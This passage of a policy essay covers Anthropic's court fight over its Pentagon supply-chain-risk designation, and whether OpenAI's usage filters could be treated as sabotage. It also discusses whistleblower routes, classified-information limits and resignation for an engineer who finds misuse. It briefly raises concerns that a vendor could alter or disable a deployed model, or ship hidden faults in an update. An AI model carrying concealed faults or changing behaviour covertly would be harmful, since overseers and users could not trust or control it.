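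The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

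On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

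For now, Anthropic has kept its red lines and lost its place in the Pentagon's systems. It told the California court that reinstating all the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon could still get frontier AI, since OpenAI reached its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. A supplier that refuses can stay out of a use it objects to, but it can prevent that use only if the other suppliers refuse too.

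### Is a supplier that can say no a security risk?

The government's first argument is about what could happen during a battle. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. A commander with missiles heading for a base could hardly wait for a company executive's approval.

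In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders can't be certain what the system will do.

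The facts give weak support to the government's case against Anthropic. Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't access a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new version before use. In court, the government dropped its argument that Anthropic might switch Claude off and claimed instead that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could hide faults in an update.

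The appeals court gave this risk more weight. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reasonable concern about depending on any AI company, but it's a better reason to buy from several companies than to label one a supply risk.

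The majority's reading of the 2018 law is more troubling for OpenAI's safeguards. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling a product and "deny" to mean declining to grant something, and that neither requires a bad motive. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On that reading, a filter that blocks the 601st search would seem to meet the definition, because OpenAI controls it and uses it to decline a request.

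Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI is more exposed to that threat than Anthropic was, because it says it can block uses during military work. The Pentagon's agreement to OpenAI's safety stack may not protect the company, because the Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's restrictions, and given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, before it changed its position.

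Much of the government's worry is that a filter will unexpectedly block something during an operation, and a contract can reduce that risk. OpenAI could give the Pentagon a list of what its filters block and let officers test them beforehand. The two sides could also agree on who may override a filter in an emergency, and OpenAI's cleared staff would review a record of each override the next day. The company would lose some power to stop an individual use, but commanders would have less reason to treat its filter as sabotage.

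### Going to an inspector general or Congress

If OpenAI does nothing, the engineer can still report the searches to government watchdogs. A federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, forbids defence contractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include violations of law related to a defence contract, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

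The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of such wrongdoing, which helps when the office relies on a legal opinion the engineer can't read. A use that breaks OpenAI's red lines but no law is a weaker basis for a report. It might still count as an abuse of authority, which the statute defines partly as an arbitrary use of power inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract.

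The law protects reports to members of Congress and congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, and courts. It also protects reports to company staff responsible for dealing with misconduct. Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list. OpenAI couldn't excuse a dismissal by saying that a Pentagon official had asked for it, unless the official gave a binding order and had the authority to do so.

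An employee who suffers reprisals for reporting misuse can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate and can take up to 180 more. If the department grants no relief, the employee can usually sue after 210 days. A successful complaint can bring reinstatement and back pay. This process deals with the employee's job, and the misuse may continue in the meantime.

The protection may not cover every embedded employee. The statute refers to contracts and grants, and an other transaction agreement is not an ordinary procurement contract, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover its staff. The statute also excludes disclosures by contractors of intelligence agencies about those agencies' activities. Other rules protect some of these people, but enforcement depends mainly on the executive branch.

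The law also doesn't give anyone a new right to disclose classified information. The engineer can use the inspector general's secure channels, or arrange to speak to cleared staff on a congressional committee. Even if the searches were illegal, giving the same details to a newspaper could be a crime under the Espionage Act, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count.

An inspector general can obtain records from across the Pentagon that OpenAI will never see, such as the broker's invoices and the lawyer's advice, and so can establish what happened better than the company can alone. But the defence secretary can block some sensitive inquiries, and the Pentagon can keep Congress waiting, as it has over the Minab school strike.

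The government also controls the engineer's clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board reviewing a worker's dismissal could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny one. Officials may not revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, but retaliation is hard to prove. An official can also decide that the engineer no longer needs to know about the programme. The engineer would then keep the clearance and the job but could no longer see the searches.

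### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees deciding whether to speak up will also consider how their company has treated others. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

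The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

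The public dispute is about METR, not the Pentagon, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. OpenAI has to enforce its rules on sensitive information, especially if it wants the government to trust it with classified work. But even if OpenAI acted in good faith, an engineer at a combatant command may see that three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information and decide that a questionable search isn't worth reporting.

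OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling embedded staff in writing whom they may contact without permission. The list could start with the people named in the whistleblower law. A report to METR would need separate permission, because the law doesn't protect it and METR's staff may not have the necessary clearances.

### Resigning

The engineer is always free to resign, and that may be the best choice for someone who refuses to take part in unlawful surveillance. Resigning can also put pressure on the company if the engineer is hard to replace or several colleagues leave together. The duty to protect classified information continues after the job ends, so the engineer could say publicly that they left over the military's use of AI, but not that an office had run 600 searches on Americans.

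OpenAI could answer that it had found no violation, and readers couldn't tell whether that was true. The engineer would also lose access to the logs, and the replacement might never notice the searches. A former employee can still go to an inspector general, but it's better to go before leaving, while the engineer can still check which office ran the searches and where the records are.
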